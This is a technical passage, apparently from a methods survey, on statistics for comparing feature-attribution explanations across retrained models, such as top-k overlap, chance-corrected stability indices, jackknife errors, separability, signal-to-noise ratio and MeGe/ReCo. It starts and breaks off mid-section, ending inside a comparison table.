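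Jaccard similarity is lower than overlap except at 0 and 1, where they are equal. Two models that share half of their top features have an overlap of 0.5 but a Jaccard similarity of 0.33. Re Depaolini and Hasson report intersection over union for the top 5, 15 and 25 per cent of each map, so comparing their figures directly with overlaps from another paper would understate the agreement between their models.

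The formula is exact for a single pair but not for an average. In the worked example, four pairs have a Jaccard similarity of 1/2, one has 1 and one has 1/5, so the mean is 3.2/6, or 0.533. Converting the mean overlap of 0.667 gives 0.5. The conversion curve bends upwards, so pairs with high overlap raise the mean Jaccard similarity by more than pairs with low overlap reduce it. The mean Jaccard similarity is therefore never below the converted mean overlap, and the two are equal only if all pairs have the same overlap. In the alternative example, where every pair shares two features, the mean Jaccard similarity is exactly 0.5. The counts $h_f$ have the same total, but they are not enough to calculate the mean Jaccard similarity, which requires the overlap of each pair.

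The gap also appears in published results. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) compares the top four image regions that one method selected with k = 6 to the four it selected with k = 4. The reported overlap is 0.4325 and the reported Jaccard similarity is 0.2991, whereas converting the overlap to a Jaccard similarity would have given 0.276. These sets do not come from different seeds, but the arithmetic is the same.

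A third statistic gives a different number for the same four sets. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, compute the share of sets that include each token, then average those shares over all tokens that are in at least one set. In the example, the shares are 1, 3/4, 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4, and their mean is 0.6. The "agreement" among these sets could therefore be reported as 0.667, 0.533 or 0.6, which makes a figure hard to use without its formula.

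### Choices that change the result

Attribution scores can be negative, which means the feature counts against the predicted class. Apicella and colleagues define the top-k set by the highest scores, whereas Krishna and colleagues and Müller and colleagues rank features by magnitude and ignore the sign. Suppose two models label a film review as positive, and the word *slow* has the largest magnitude in both, scoring −0.8 in one and +0.8 in the other. Ranking by magnitude puts *slow* in both sets and treats it as agreement, although the word counts against the label in one model and for it in the other. Krishna and colleagues therefore also define "sign agreement", which counts a shared feature only if its sign matches. Müller and colleagues computed the overlap with and without this requirement. Requiring matching signs produced more disagreement on news texts and on measurements of dry beans,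 but the two versions nearly coincided on the other two datasets. Saliency scores based on the length of a gradient are never negative, so the requirement makes no difference for them.

The way ties are broken can change the overlap when many scores are exactly zero, but few papers state their rule. Occlusion, for instance, gives a black corner of an image a score of zero if the filler is also black. Suppose that k = 3 and that, in both models, feature 1 scores above zero and the other nine features score exactly zero. A program that breaks ties by position will fill both sets with the same two irrelevant features and report an overlap of 1. Breaking ties at random would give about 0.48 on average. Kamp and colleagues, who broke ties in human ratings at random, note that this itself adds variability.

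For text, the overlap depends on whether the features are words or pieces of words. CamemBERT splits rare words into pieces, and Bogaert and colleagues merge the pieces' scores into one score per word. Without merging, a long word can take up several places in the top-k set. In the review that Zafar and colleagues analysed, the two halves of *deftly* filled two of one model's six places. If the other model had also relied on *deftly*, the word would have added two matches. The merging method also matters, because adding the pieces' scores favours long words and averaging them does not.

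In images, the scored unit can be much smaller than what a person would call a feature. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the top 10 per cent in the experiments by Apicella and colleagues is about 307 colour values, up to three of which can come from the same pixel. If two networks both rely on a dog's ear but their highest scores fall on neighbouring pixels, the overlap is zero. Scoring larger regions avoids this. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images with a 16 × 16 grid, and Re Depaolini and Hasson apply LIME to at most 150 patches of similar colour and texture. But if the regions are too large, two networks that rely on different details in the same region will seem to agree.

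Another option is to keep the small features and give partial credit for similar ones. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) compared such measures with an unadjusted one on all 16,384 combinations of two subsets of seven features, and their assessments differed strongly. Partial credit would suit both correlated features and neighbouring pixels, but it would hide the difference between two models that rely on different near-duplicates.

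The choice of k has the most obvious effect on the result. Kamp and colleagues point out that agreement generally rises as k approaches the length of the sentence, and it reaches 1 when k includes every token. Müller and colleagues used k = 11 for news texts that average 43 words. A fixed k makes short texts look consistent. In a text of 12 words, for example, any two sets of 11 share at least ten words, so their overlap is at least about 0.91.

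Setting k as a percentage adjusts for length but can leave too few features to compare. The top 5 per cent is about 31 features in ISOLET, a dataset of spoken letters with 617 features, but only about one in Waveform, which has 21, so every comparison there gives either 0 or 1. Kamp and colleagues propose choosing k from the scores, by selecting each token that scores higher than both of its neighbours and above the sentence average. For the same sentences, this selected an average of 4.5 tokens with one version of SHAP and 7.3 with Integrated Gradients. Two models' sets can then differ in size, so there is no single k to divide by, and Jaccard similarity is easier to apply.

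Finally, some studies average the relevance scores over the whole dataset first and take one top-k set per model. This can reverse the result. Take two inputs, two features and k = 1:

| | Model A: feature 1 | Model A: feature 2 | Model B: feature 1 | Model B: feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Second input | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.3 |

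The top feature differs between the models for both inputs, so the overlap per input is 0. Yet feature 1 has the higher average relevance in both models, so the pooled overlap is 1. Pooling may be adequate for finding which variables matter across a population, but an applicant who has been refused a loan needs the overlap for her own case.

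## How high must the overlap be to mean anything?

Two models can share some of their top features by chance, so an overlap is informative only when compared with the overlap expected by chance. If each model picked its k features at random from the d available, each feature in one set would have a probability of k/d of also being in the other, so the expected overlap would be k/d. In the four-model example, where k = 3 and d = 10, the overlap expected by chance is 0.3, which makes the observed 0.667 less impressive than it looks.

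A single pair of random sets may share more or fewer features than this. The number they share follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing without replacement. Dividing its standard deviation by k gives the spread of the overlap, which simplifies to

$$\sigma = \frac{1 - k/d}{\sqrt{d-1}}$$

If k is a fixed percentage of d, the expected overlap is about the same for every dataset, but the spread shrinks as the number of features grows. The top 10 per cent of features in two of the datasets from the experiments by Apicella and colleagues show how large the difference can be:

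| | Waveform | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Features (d) | 21 | 3,072 |
| Top 10 per cent (k) | 2 | 307 |
| Expected overlap by chance | 0.095 | 0.100 |
| Spread of the overlap | 0.20 | 0.016 |
| Probability of sharing at least one feature | 19% | almost 100% |
| Probability of an overlap of 0.5 or more | 19% | almost 0% |

High overlaps are much less likely to arise by accident on CIFAR-10 than on tabular data. An overlap of 0.5 occurs in about one in five random comparisons on Waveform, while on CIFAR-10 it would be about 25 standard deviations above the expected value. Apicella and colleagues suggest instead that incidental agreement is more likely on CIFAR-10, because the top 10 per cent covers far more values there, and offer this as one possible reason why the source of randomness made less difference on images. Two random image maps are almost certain to share some top values, but the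 overlap is a proportion, and its expected value is about the same for images and tabular data.

That last figure is too extreme because it depends on the 3,072 colour values being unrelated, and neighbouring pixels tend to have similar relevance. If relevance came in squares of 4 × 4 pixels, a CIFAR-10 photograph would have 64 of them, and the top 10 per cent would be about six. The expected overlap would still be close to 0.10, but the spread would rise from 0.016 to 0.11. Correlation between neighbours makes accidental agreement more variable but no higher on average, provided that the patches are equally likely to fall anywhere in the picture. Averaging over many inputs reduces the spread, so the spread matters most when explaining a single prediction.

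### Correcting for chance

Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, proposed to measure how far an observed agreement has moved from its chance level towards its maximum. For an overlap $o$, the index is

$$I = \frac{o - k/d}{1 - k/d}$$

The corrected index equals 1 for identical sets and averages 0 for random ones. A negative value means that the sets share less than expected by chance. In the four-model example, the mean overlap of 0.667 becomes (0.667 − 0.3)/0.7, or 0.524. To show why the correction matters, Kuncheva generated ten random rankings of the same features and compared their top sets at every size. The corrected index stayed near zero, while Jaccard similarity rose with the size of the sets, even though the rankings were unrelated. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* likewise found that its one adjusted measure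 without a chance correction gave very different assessments from all the others.

The correction has the largest effect when k is close to d. In the earlier 12-word example with k = 11, the lowest possible overlap, 0.91, is slightly below the chance level of 0.917 and has an index of −0.09. With the same k, the chance level for a 43-word text is only 0.26. When texts differ in length, researchers should therefore correct the overlap for each text before averaging. When k and d are fixed, correcting before or after averaging gives the same result.

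In *A systematic evaluation of explainable AI methods*, Zuo, Yang and Zhao (2026) applied Kuncheva's index to networks that predict the survival of cancer patients from the activity of 2,000 genes. They trained 50 networks for each of 15 types of cancer and compared the networks' top 100 genes, of which two networks would share about five by chance (an overlap of 0.05). Permutation feature importance, which shuffles a gene's values between patients and measures how much worse the predictions become, had a median index of about 0.02, or about seven shared genes. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, had a median above 0.41 for one type of brain tumour, or about 44 shared genes. The 50 networks learned from different portions of the data, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the seed.

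Kuncheva's index requires all sets to have the same size. Nogueira and colleagues removed this restriction, which makes their estimator suitable for methods that choose k separately for each map. They compared 15 existing measures of stability, found that none had all five of the properties they considered essential, and constructed one that does:

$$\hat\Phi = 1 - \frac{\sum_f s_f^2}{\bar k\,(1 - \bar k/d)}$$

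Here $s_f^2$ is the same sample variance of feature $f$ as in the formula for the average number of shared features, and $\bar k$ is the average size of the sets. The denominator is what the variances would add up to if the models selected features at random. In the four-model example, the variances add up to 1 and the denominator is 3 × 0.7 = 2.1, so the index is again 1 − 1/2.1 ≈ 0.524. The two indices always match when $k$ is fixed.

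The estimator is also identical to Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement between raters, if each model is treated as a rater that sorts features into "selected" and "not selected". Nogueira and colleagues therefore borrow a scale from research on rater agreement, on which values below 0.40 are poor and values above 0.75 are excellent. These limits correspond to overlaps of 0.46 and 0.78 if k is 10 per cent of d, and to 0.58 and 0.83 if k is 30 per cent of d. The four-model example would count as "intermediate to good". The limits are conventions for judging raters, and passing one is not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

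### Baselines that are harder to beat

The correction assumes that every feature is equally likely to enter a top-k set. But the subject of a photograph is usually near the centre, and relevance maps may give central pixels higher values whatever the subject is. Suppose that the top 307 values for a CIFAR-10 photograph always came from the central 16 × 16 pixels, which hold 768 values, and were random within that area. The expected overlap between two models would be 307/768, or 0.40. Kuncheva's index would then be 0.33, which would suggest modest agreement, although the models would agree only that the most relevant values are near the centre.

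The same can happen in text. For a sentence of 20 tokens with k = 5, maps that picked tokens uniformly at random would have an expected overlap of 0.25. If every map included the last word and the full stop and picked the other three tokens at random, the expected overlap would be 0.5.

In general, if feature $f$ enters each model's set with probability $p_f$, the expected overlap of two independent sets is

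$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_f p_f^2$$

which is lowest when all the probabilities are equal. Uniform chance is therefore the easiest baseline to beat whenever the models favour the same positions. A result below it is a clear sign of trouble, but a result above it may reflect nothing more than a shared habit.

A more demanding baseline is the overlap between attributions from untrained networks, which have the same architecture but random weights. If two untrained networks have an overlap of 0.4 on the same image, the architecture, attribution method and image produce that much agreement without any learning. (A later section covers how trained and untrained models compare in practice, which bears on faithfulness.) With a pretrained encoder, researchers have to decide what "untrained" means. Randomising only the classification head keeps what the encoder learned in pretraining, so it tests only what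 fine-tuning added. Randomising the whole network tests the combined effect of pretraining and fine-tuning.

Researchers can also train the networks on shuffled labels, which leaves each text or image unchanged but gives it a random label. These networks are fully trained on realistic inputs, but have no real connection between features and classes to learn. Any overlap between their explanations must have other causes, such as a tendency of training to give more weight to rare words or bright pixels. This baseline takes as much computation as the original experiment. The networks may also predict different classes for most inputs, so researchers need to explain the score for the same class in both.

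Comparing maps of different inputs requires no extra training. The overlap between model A's map for one photograph and model B's map for another shows how much agreement comes from patterns that appear in the maps whatever the photograph, such as high relevance near the centre. The result needs more careful interpretation for tabular data. If two credit models both rely heavily on income for every applicant, their explanations of different applicants will overlap heavily, and this agreement is real. The comparison then shows how much of the agreement is specific to each applicant, rather than how much is spurious.

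Researchers can replace k/d in the correction with the mean overlap of whichever baseline they choose, because Kuncheva's general formula works with any expected value. An observed overlap of 0.6 is corrected to 0.56 if the baseline is a uniform chance level of 0.1, but to only 0.33 if the baseline is untrained networks with a mean overlap of 0.4.

### Pairs that share a model are not independent

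An overlap also needs a margin of error, and calculating one as if the pairs of models were independent gives the wrong result. Four models make six pairs, but each model belongs to three of them, so one unusual model can lower half of the overlaps at once. The six overlaps therefore contain less information than six independent measurements would.

In the four-model example, the overlaps are 1, 1/3 and four values of 2/3. Their standard deviation is 0.21, and dividing it by the square root of six gives a standard error of about 0.09. A method called the jackknife instead leaves out one model at a time, along with all its pairs, and recalculates the mean. Without A or without D, the mean overlap is 0.556. Without B or without C, it is 0.778. The standard error follows from how far these values lie from their average:

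$$\sqrt{\frac{M-1}{M}\sum_i\big(\bar S_{(-i)} - \bar S_{(\cdot)}\big)^2} = \sqrt{\frac{3}{4}\cdot 4\cdot\Big(\frac{1}{9}\Big)^2} \approx 0.19$$

This is more than twice the naive figure. Two standard errors on either side of 0.667 would run from about 0.28 to above 1, so the size of the agreement is very uncertain.

Four models can be enough to reject uniform chance, even if it remains unclear whether the overlap is moderate or nearly perfect. If the sets were random, the overlaps of pairs that share a model would be uncorrelated, because a random set is expected to share as much with one fixed set as with any other. A single overlap would have a standard deviation of 0.233 when k = 3 and d = 10, so the mean of the six pairwise overlaps would have a standard error of 0.095. The observed mean is almost four standard errors above the chance level of 0.3.

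Nogueira and colleagues give a formula for a confidence interval that treats the models, not the pairs, as the independent observations. For the four-model example, it gives a standard error of 0.12 for the corrected index and a 95 per cent interval from 0.29 to 0.76. The jackknife error on the same scale is 0.27. The two differ because the formula is an approximation for large numbers of models. For top-k sets of a fixed size, the jackknife error is about 32 per cent larger than the formula's with ten models, but only 3 per cent larger with 100. In Nogueira and colleagues' simulations with 100 feature sets, the 95 per cent intervals contained the true value in about 94 per cent of cases. Either method is therefore adequate with 100 seeds, but both are rough with four, and the wider interval is safer to report.

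The problem grows with the number of inputs. A pool of 100 networks and the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 allow up to 49.5 million comparisons, and a standard error that treated them all as independent would be almost zero, even though there are only 100 networks. Apicella and colleagues' error bars show the standard deviation of the individual comparisons, which describes how much overlap varies between pairs and images but not how precisely they know the mean. A jackknife for the mean would remove one network at a time, along with its comparisons on every image. Apicella and colleagues did resample their pools to check whether 100 networks were enough, but only for the proportion of networks in the Rashomon set, not for the overlap.

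### One average, different patterns

Even a precise average that is far above chance can describe very different situations. For example, ten models with k = 9 might form two groups of five. Models in the same group have the same nine features, and the two groups have none in common. Of the 45 pairs, 20 have an overlap of 1 and 25 have an overlap of 0, so the mean is 0.44. Or all ten models might share four features, and each might add five that no other model has. Every pair then has an overlap of 4/9, so the mean is again 0.44.

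Someone given an explanation from one of the models would want to know which case applied. If all ten models share four features, those four would stay in the explanation whatever the seed. If the models form two groups, changing the seed would replace every feature when the new model is in the other group and none when it is in the same group. The duplicated features discussed earlier could produce such groups. A chance correction cannot distinguish the two cases, because it depends only on the mean overlap.

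Counting how many models select each feature separates the two cases. With two groups, 18 features are in five sets each, whereas in the other case four features are in all ten sets and 50 are in one. But suppose that each model picked its own mixture of nine from the same 18 features, and that each feature again ended up in five sets. The counts and the mean overlap would be the same as for the two groups, although no groups exist. Only the overlaps of individual pairs would show the difference. In a table of all pairs with similar models next to each other, groups show up as blocks of high values.

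### Searching for groups with EvoXplain

*Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (Bensmail, 2026) describes EvoXplain, a procedure that looks for such groups automatically. It trains many models and explains each one with a list of relevance scores, averaged over 200 patients not used in training. It then compares the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists are proportional and −1 if they are exact opposites. The comparison uses all the scores rather than only the top k.

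EvoXplain uses k-means clustering to sort the explanations into two groups, then three, and so on up to eight. For each number of groups, it calculates a silhouette score, which is high if explanations lie much closer to their own group than to the nearest other one. It accepts the highest-scoring grouping if the score is at least 0.15. If no grouping passes, the models may agree or their explanations may be scattered, so EvoXplain also scales all the explanations to the same length and averages them. The average stays close to that length if the explanations point the same way and shrinks towards zero if they point in all directions. As Bensmail notes, this coherence measure carries the same information as the mean pairwise cosine similarity, so by itself it can miss groups, as a mean overlap can.

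The main experiment used logistic regression, a linear classifier, to separate tumours from normal tissue using 1,000 genes. Bensmail split the patients into training and test sets in 100 ways and, for each split, fitted models with 100 strengths of regularisation, a penalty that keeps the weights small. The 10,000 models had a mean accuracy of 98.4 per cent. With LIME, EvoXplain found two groups in every split, but with SHAP it found between two and six. Bensmail concludes that the explanations change gradually with the strength of the penalty and that the number of groups depends on the attribution method.

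The lists at the two ends of this range shared about 34 of their top 50 genes (a Jaccard similarity of 0.505), where chance would give 2.5. That is substantial agreement even after correcting for chance, but the lists still differed in ways a biologist would notice. The gene HMGCS2 was in the strongly regularised group's top 50 in 73 of the 100 splits and never in the weakly regularised group's top 50.

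For a given dataset and penalty, this kind of logistic regression has only one best solution, so every starting point leads to the same model and none of this variation comes from random seeds. The first version of EvoXplain reported groups among logistic regressions on breast cancer data and on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending. For the same reason, those groups are not evidence about random initialisation if the strength of the penalty also varied.

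Bensmail varied only the seed for two other types of model on the tumour data. Gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, concentrated on one explanation. Among deep neural networks, most explanations pointed in one direction, but a minority pointed the opposite way. A reversed explanation need not mean that the network used the genes in the opposite way, because the scores explain the output for only one class, before it becomes a probability, and the prediction depends on how that output compares with the output for the other class. A perfectly reversed explanation would have a top-k overlap of 1 with the majority if researchers rank features by magnitude, but could have an overlap of 0 if they rank by the highest scores.

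## Do other measures of agreement give the same verdict?

Top-k overlap uses relevance scores only to choose k features, so it ignores the size of the scores and the rest of the map. Measures that use the whole map can disagree with it. Two models can have identical top-k sets but score zero on another measure of consistency, or share no top-k features but have almost perfectly correlated maps.

### Telling two models' explanations apart

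Watson and colleagues measured consistency by how hard it is to tell which of two models an explanation came from. They computed relevance maps from both models and trained a logistic regression to identify the source model from the map alone. If $M_{(a,b)}$ is its accuracy for models $a$ and $b$, averaged over ten-fold cross-validation, and $P$ is the number of pairs of models, the consistency score is

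$$C = 1 - \frac{1}{P}\sum_{(a,b)} 2\,\big|M_{(a,b)} - 0.5\big|$$

Guessing would be right half the time, so an accuracy of 0.5 gives a consistency of 1 and an accuracy of 1 gives a consistency of 0.

Watson and colleagues' best-known result, from 2021, is a consistency of about 33 per cent for deep networks and 94 per cent for kernel methods. The 33 per cent comes from SHAP maps of one architecture, DenseNet-121, trained with different seeds to detect fluid in the lungs on chest X-rays. At that consistency, the logistic regression identified the right network for about 83 per cent of the maps. Watson and colleagues say they calculate consistency by summing over pairs of models, so the 33 per cent figure rests on only six pairs. With Integrated Gradients, changing the seed gave a consistency of about 20 per cent.

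The 94 per cent comes from support vector machines (SVMs), which classify an input by its similarity to selected training examples. These SVMs classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, not X-rays. Single neural networks scored between 0 and 7 per cent with SHAP on the same digits, so the gap is even wider when the data match. But SVM training has one best solution, so changing the seed makes very little difference. The result supports Watson and colleagues' view that random training causes the inconsistency. It doesn't show that an SVM's explanation would match one from a different kind of model that is equally accurate.

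Watson and colleagues chose this measure because they thought cosine similarity and root mean square error would miss small but important changes. The measure is very sensitive. Suppose two models give nine of ten features the same scores on every input, and the three highest scores are always among those nine. The tenth feature, a pixel in the black corner of an image, always scores 0 in one model and 0.01 in the other. The top-3 overlap is 1, but the consistency is 0 because a logistic regression can identify the model every time from the corner pixel's score.

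Watson and colleagues published difference maps for three X-rays. The maps show changes in the lungs and heart as well as in the background, so the networks probably disagreed about more than empty corners. But the score alone doesn't show which differences the logistic regression used. It also can't fall any further once the logistic regression is always right. Two of the MNIST architectures scored exactly 0, so their scores don't show which was less consistent.

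The measure can also miss complete disagreement, because the logistic regression does not take into account which input each map explains. In the earlier pooling example, the overlap was 0 for both inputs, but model B's two maps were model A's in the opposite order. The two collections of maps are identical, so no classifier could distinguish them, and the consistency is 1.

### Signal, noise and correlation

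For text, *A Question on the Explainability of Large Language Models* (2024) proposed a signal-to-noise ratio, on the preliminary assumption that readers can understand only the mean score of each word. Let $a_{s,w}$ be the score of word $w$ in the model with seed $s$, and $\bar a_w$ the word's mean score over all seeds. For a text of $n$ words,

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_w(\bar a_w)}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_w \mathrm{Var}_s(a_{s,w})}$$

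The signal (the numerator) is large if the mean explanation gives some words clearly higher scores than others. The noise (the denominator) is large if the scores of individual words change a lot from seed to seed.

In *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, Bogaert and colleagues tested this ratio on hand-made pairs of explanations for a four-word text. The numbers below recreate their cases. The mean explanation is (0.3, 0.5, 0.3, 0.5) in every row, and each variance is the sum of squared deviations divided by the number of values.

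| Case | Model A | Model B | SNR | Correlation of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large offset | 0.5, 0.7, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Second and fourth scores swapped between models | 0.5, 0.3, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.7 | 0.25 | −1 |
| Small offset | 0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| All noise on the first word | 0.5, 0.5, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.5 | 1 | 0.17 |

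In the first row, both models rank the second and fourth words highest. In the second row, they rank the words in opposite orders, but the signal-to-noise ratio is the same because the swap doesn't change the mean or variance of any word's scores. The reversal does change the correlation, but the size of the offset affects only the ratio. For a user who wants to know which words mattered most, missing an offset is less serious than missing a reversal, unless the offset is large enough to turn positive scores negative.

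The last two rows have the same ratio, although the models differ on every word in one and on only one word in the other. Bogaert and colleagues therefore recommend correlation for comparing many texts or settings, and box plots of each word's scores for studying a single text. An average over words can also hide differences between their own models. When they kept only the seven highest scores in each explanation of a 51-word text, the explanations from the 100 models with a frozen encoder contained just ten different words in total, while those from the fine-tuned models covered most of the text.

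The ratio is also biased, because errors in estimating the mean scores count as signal. If the explanations were pure noise, averaging over $m$ seeds would still leave differences between the words' means, and the ratio would be about $1/m$ instead of 0. This bias is negligible with 100 seeds but not with three. At the other extreme, the ratio tends to infinity as the noise approaches zero.

To estimate the correlation without bias, researchers compare each explanation with the mean of the others:

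$$\bar\rho = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{s=1}^{m} \rho\big(a_s,\ \bar a_{-s}\big)$$

where $\bar a_{-s}$ is the mean explanation without model $s$. Leaving the model out matters most when there are few models. In the second row of the table, comparing each map with the mean of both gives −1 for A and 1 for B, which average to 0, even though the two maps are exact opposites. The leave-one-out estimate is −1. Bogaert and colleagues first left out a tenth of the models at a time, and Loncour and colleagues later left out one.

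For a confidence interval, Bogaert and colleagues convert each correlation with the Fisher transform, $F = \operatorname{arctanh}(\rho)$, which makes the values roughly normal. They take the mean $\bar F$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma$ of the transformed values, and convert the limits back:

$$\left[\tanh\!\left(\bar F - \frac{2\hat\sigma}{\sqrt m}\right),\ \tanh\!\left(\bar F + \frac{2\hat\sigma}{\sqrt m}\right)\right]$$

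For 100 models with $\bar F = 0.867$ and $\hat\sigma = 0.3$, the average correlation is 0.70 and the interval is 0.67 to 0.73. The formula treats the correlations as independent, although any two of the reference means share nearly all their models. This probably matters little with 100 models, because the reference mean hardly changes when one model is left out, but with only a few models the interval is only a rough estimate.

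A correlation with the mean is higher than the typical correlation between two models, because averaging removes much of the noise from one side of the comparison. If all pairs of maps have the same correlation $r$ and their scores are equally spread out, then

$$\bar\rho = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1+(m-2)\,r}{m-1}}}$$

which approaches $\sqrt r$ as the number of models grows. With 100 models, a score of 0.70 therefore corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.49 between two individual models. Five models with the same pairwise correlation would score 0.62. Bogaert and colleagues use the mean because it saves computation, but someone who receives an explanation from one model and later another from its replacement is in the position that the pairwise figure describes.

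Chance is also a problem for correlation with the mean. Loncour and colleagues trained models to detect whether a ten-word sentence contained the name "John". In sentences without it, no word was evidence for the label, yet the correlation was about 0.7, while random explanations would give about 0. Words at the beginning and end of the sentence, and next to where the name would have been, tended to score higher. The correlation was closer to 1 for sentences that did contain "John", so 0.7 was low for this task, but in another study the same figure might be taken as substantial agreement.

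The result also depends on how many words the comparison includes. *Explanation Variability in Text Classification* (Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues, 2026) compared 100 CamemBERT models with about 40 people who highlighted the words behind their own choice between "news" and "opinion". Keeping only the top word lowered the correlation for both groups, but far more for the models; people tended to agree on the most important words. The models were also more consistent on news than on opinion pieces when all words were included, but this difference disappeared for the top word alone.

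### Ranking every feature

Spearman's rank correlation replaces the scores with their ranks and then correlates the ranks. For two maps of $d$ features without ties, it is

$$\rho_S = 1 - \frac{6\sum_f \Delta_f^2}{d(d^2-1)}$$

where $\Delta_f$ is the difference between the two ranks of feature $f$. It ignores offsets and rescaling, and it needs no choice of k. But a move from rank 91 to rank 96 counts as much as a move from rank 1 to rank 6, although few users would care about the first.

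Rank correlation can differ greatly from top-k overlap. Suppose two models each rank 100 features. If they rank the same five features first, in the same order, and the other 95 at random, their top-5 overlap is 1 but their expected rank correlation is only 0.14. If their rankings are instead identical except that the top five features swap places with the next five, with the order within each group unchanged, the overlap is 0 but the rank correlation is 0.998. Image maps are especially prone to low rank correlation despite agreement on the top features, because most of their pixels may be irrelevant.

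### Requiring explanations to differ when predictions differ

Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, based two measures on rank correlation. They divided each image dataset into five folds and trained five networks, each leaving out a different fold. For every image, they compared the map from the network that had not trained on it with the maps from the four that had. The distance $\delta$ between two maps was one minus the absolute value of their Spearman correlation.

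They sorted these distances into two sets. $\mathcal S^{=}$ contains the distances for images that both networks classified correctly, and $\mathcal S^{\neq}$ those for images that only one of them did. They ignored images that both got wrong. Mean generalisability, or MeGe, depends only on $\bar\delta_{=}$, the average distance in the first set:

$$\mathrm{MeGe} = \frac{1}{1+\bar\delta_{=}}$$

Relative consistency, or ReCo, looks for a threshold $\gamma$ that separates the two sets:

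$$\mathrm{ReCo} = \max_{\gamma}\ \mathrm{TPR}(\gamma) + \mathrm{TNR}(\gamma) - 1$$

Here TPR is the share of the distances up to $\gamma$ that come from $\mathcal S^{=}$, and TNR is the share of the distances above $\gamma$ that come from $\mathcal S^{\neq}$. These abbreviations usually stand for different ratios. Suppose the distances are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 when both networks are right, and 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 when only one is. MeGe is 1/1.3, or 0.77. The best threshold is 0.6, where TPR is 4/5 and TNR is 1, so ReCo is 0.8.

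ReCo is based on the idea that one explanation cannot account for two contradictory outcomes. If a map explains why one network classifies an image as a cat, it should not also explain why another network classifies the same image as a dog. This requirement guards against a weakness of every measure that rewards only agreement. A method that ignored the network and traced the outlines in the photograph would produce the same map for every seed. Its top-k overlap and MeGe would be perfect, but its ReCo score would be zero because no threshold could separate its two sets of distances.

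On CIFAR-10, Fel and colleagues found that MeGe and ReCo ranked two explanation methods differently. Integrated Gradients had a slightly higher MeGe than RISE, which hides random parts of the image (0.58 against 0.56), but a much lower ReCo (0.11 against 0.52). Fel and colleagues suspect that multiplying by the input, as Integrated Gradients does, raises MeGe artificially because the image itself then dominates both of the maps being compared.

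But the requirement is not always fair. Two sentiment classifiers might both rely on the word *sick*, with one treating it as an insult and the other as slang for "excellent". A map of magnitudes would correctly highlight *sick* in both, although the predictions differ. Signed scores for the same class could show the difference, but Fel and colleagues' distance uses the absolute correlation, so it treats a completely reversed ranking as identical. Images that one network misclassifies are also likely to be harder, and explanations may vary more on hard images regardless of the predictions.

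Both scores also need care for numerical reasons. A single extreme distance can determine ReCo. If 90 of 100 distances belong to $\mathcal S^{=}$ but the largest belongs to $\mathcal S^{\neq}$, a threshold just below the largest gives a TNR of 1 and a TPR of 90/99, so ReCo is at least 0.91 however the other distances are arranged. The histograms of the two sets, which Fel and colleagues also published, are therefore worth checking. MeGe should never fall below 0.5, because the distance cannot exceed 1. Yet Fel and colleagues report 0.36 for SmoothGrad on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so that figure must come from a different distance or scaling. Their MeGe scores are safer to use for comparing methods than as absolute levels of agreement.

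The networks differ in their training folds because Fel and colleagues took the idea from algorithmic stability, the study of how much a trained model changes when one example is removed from its training data. They wanted to know whether the explanation of an image would stay the same if the network had not trained on that image. Two networks that had both memorised it might agree for that reason alone. However, any two of the networks share only three of the four folds that each trained on, so a low MeGe could reflect the different data, the different random choices in training, or both. MeGe measures consistency across seeds only if all the networks train on the same images.

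### The Explanation Reliability Index

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same conversion as MeGe for several kinds of change. Its Explanation Reliability Index is $1/(1+\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the average distance between explanations before and after the change. The index has separate versions for noise in the input, redundant features, shifts in the data, successive moments in a time series, and changes to the model.

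ERI-M, the version for model changes, covers both successive checkpoints of one training run and retraining with different seeds. Its definition assumes that the two sets of weights are close together, which is reasonable for neighbouring checkpoints but not for networks that started from different random weights. The experiments used checkpoints, so Integrated Gradients' score of 0.987 on CIFAR-10, for example, shows only that its maps changed little between checkpoints. They might still change a lot with a new seed.

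The index also depends on the units of the distance. With Euclidean distance, doubling all the relevance scores doubles $\Delta$, so an index of 0.5 falls to 0.33 although the order of the features doesn't change. Sengupta and colleagues found that attribution methods ranked in much the same order under Euclidean, cosine and Wasserstein distances, so the rankings of methods may be more dependable than the index values. They also point out that a method that always returns the same explanation gets a perfect score, even though such a method had no predictive value in their test of usefulness.

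### Which changes each measure detects

The table below assumes that two models start with identical maps and that one model's maps then change. An offset adds the same constant to every score, and rescaling multiplies every score by the same positive number. The noise affects only features outside the top k and doesn't move any of them into it. MeGe appears with Spearman correlation because it uses the same ranks. The table omits ReCo because it depends on how distances vary with the predictions, not only on the difference between two maps.

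| Measure | Swapped ranks | Offset | Rescaling | Noise among irrelevant features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k overlap, by highest score | Only if a feature enters or leaves the top k | No | No | No |
| Watson and colleagues' separability | Only if the swaps change the collection of maps as a whole | Yes, if large enough to stand out from the variation between inputs | Often | Only if it forms a pattern across inputs |
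| Signal-to-noise ratio | Yes, but cannot tell them from an offset that changes the scores equally | Yes | Yes | Yes, in proportion to its variance |
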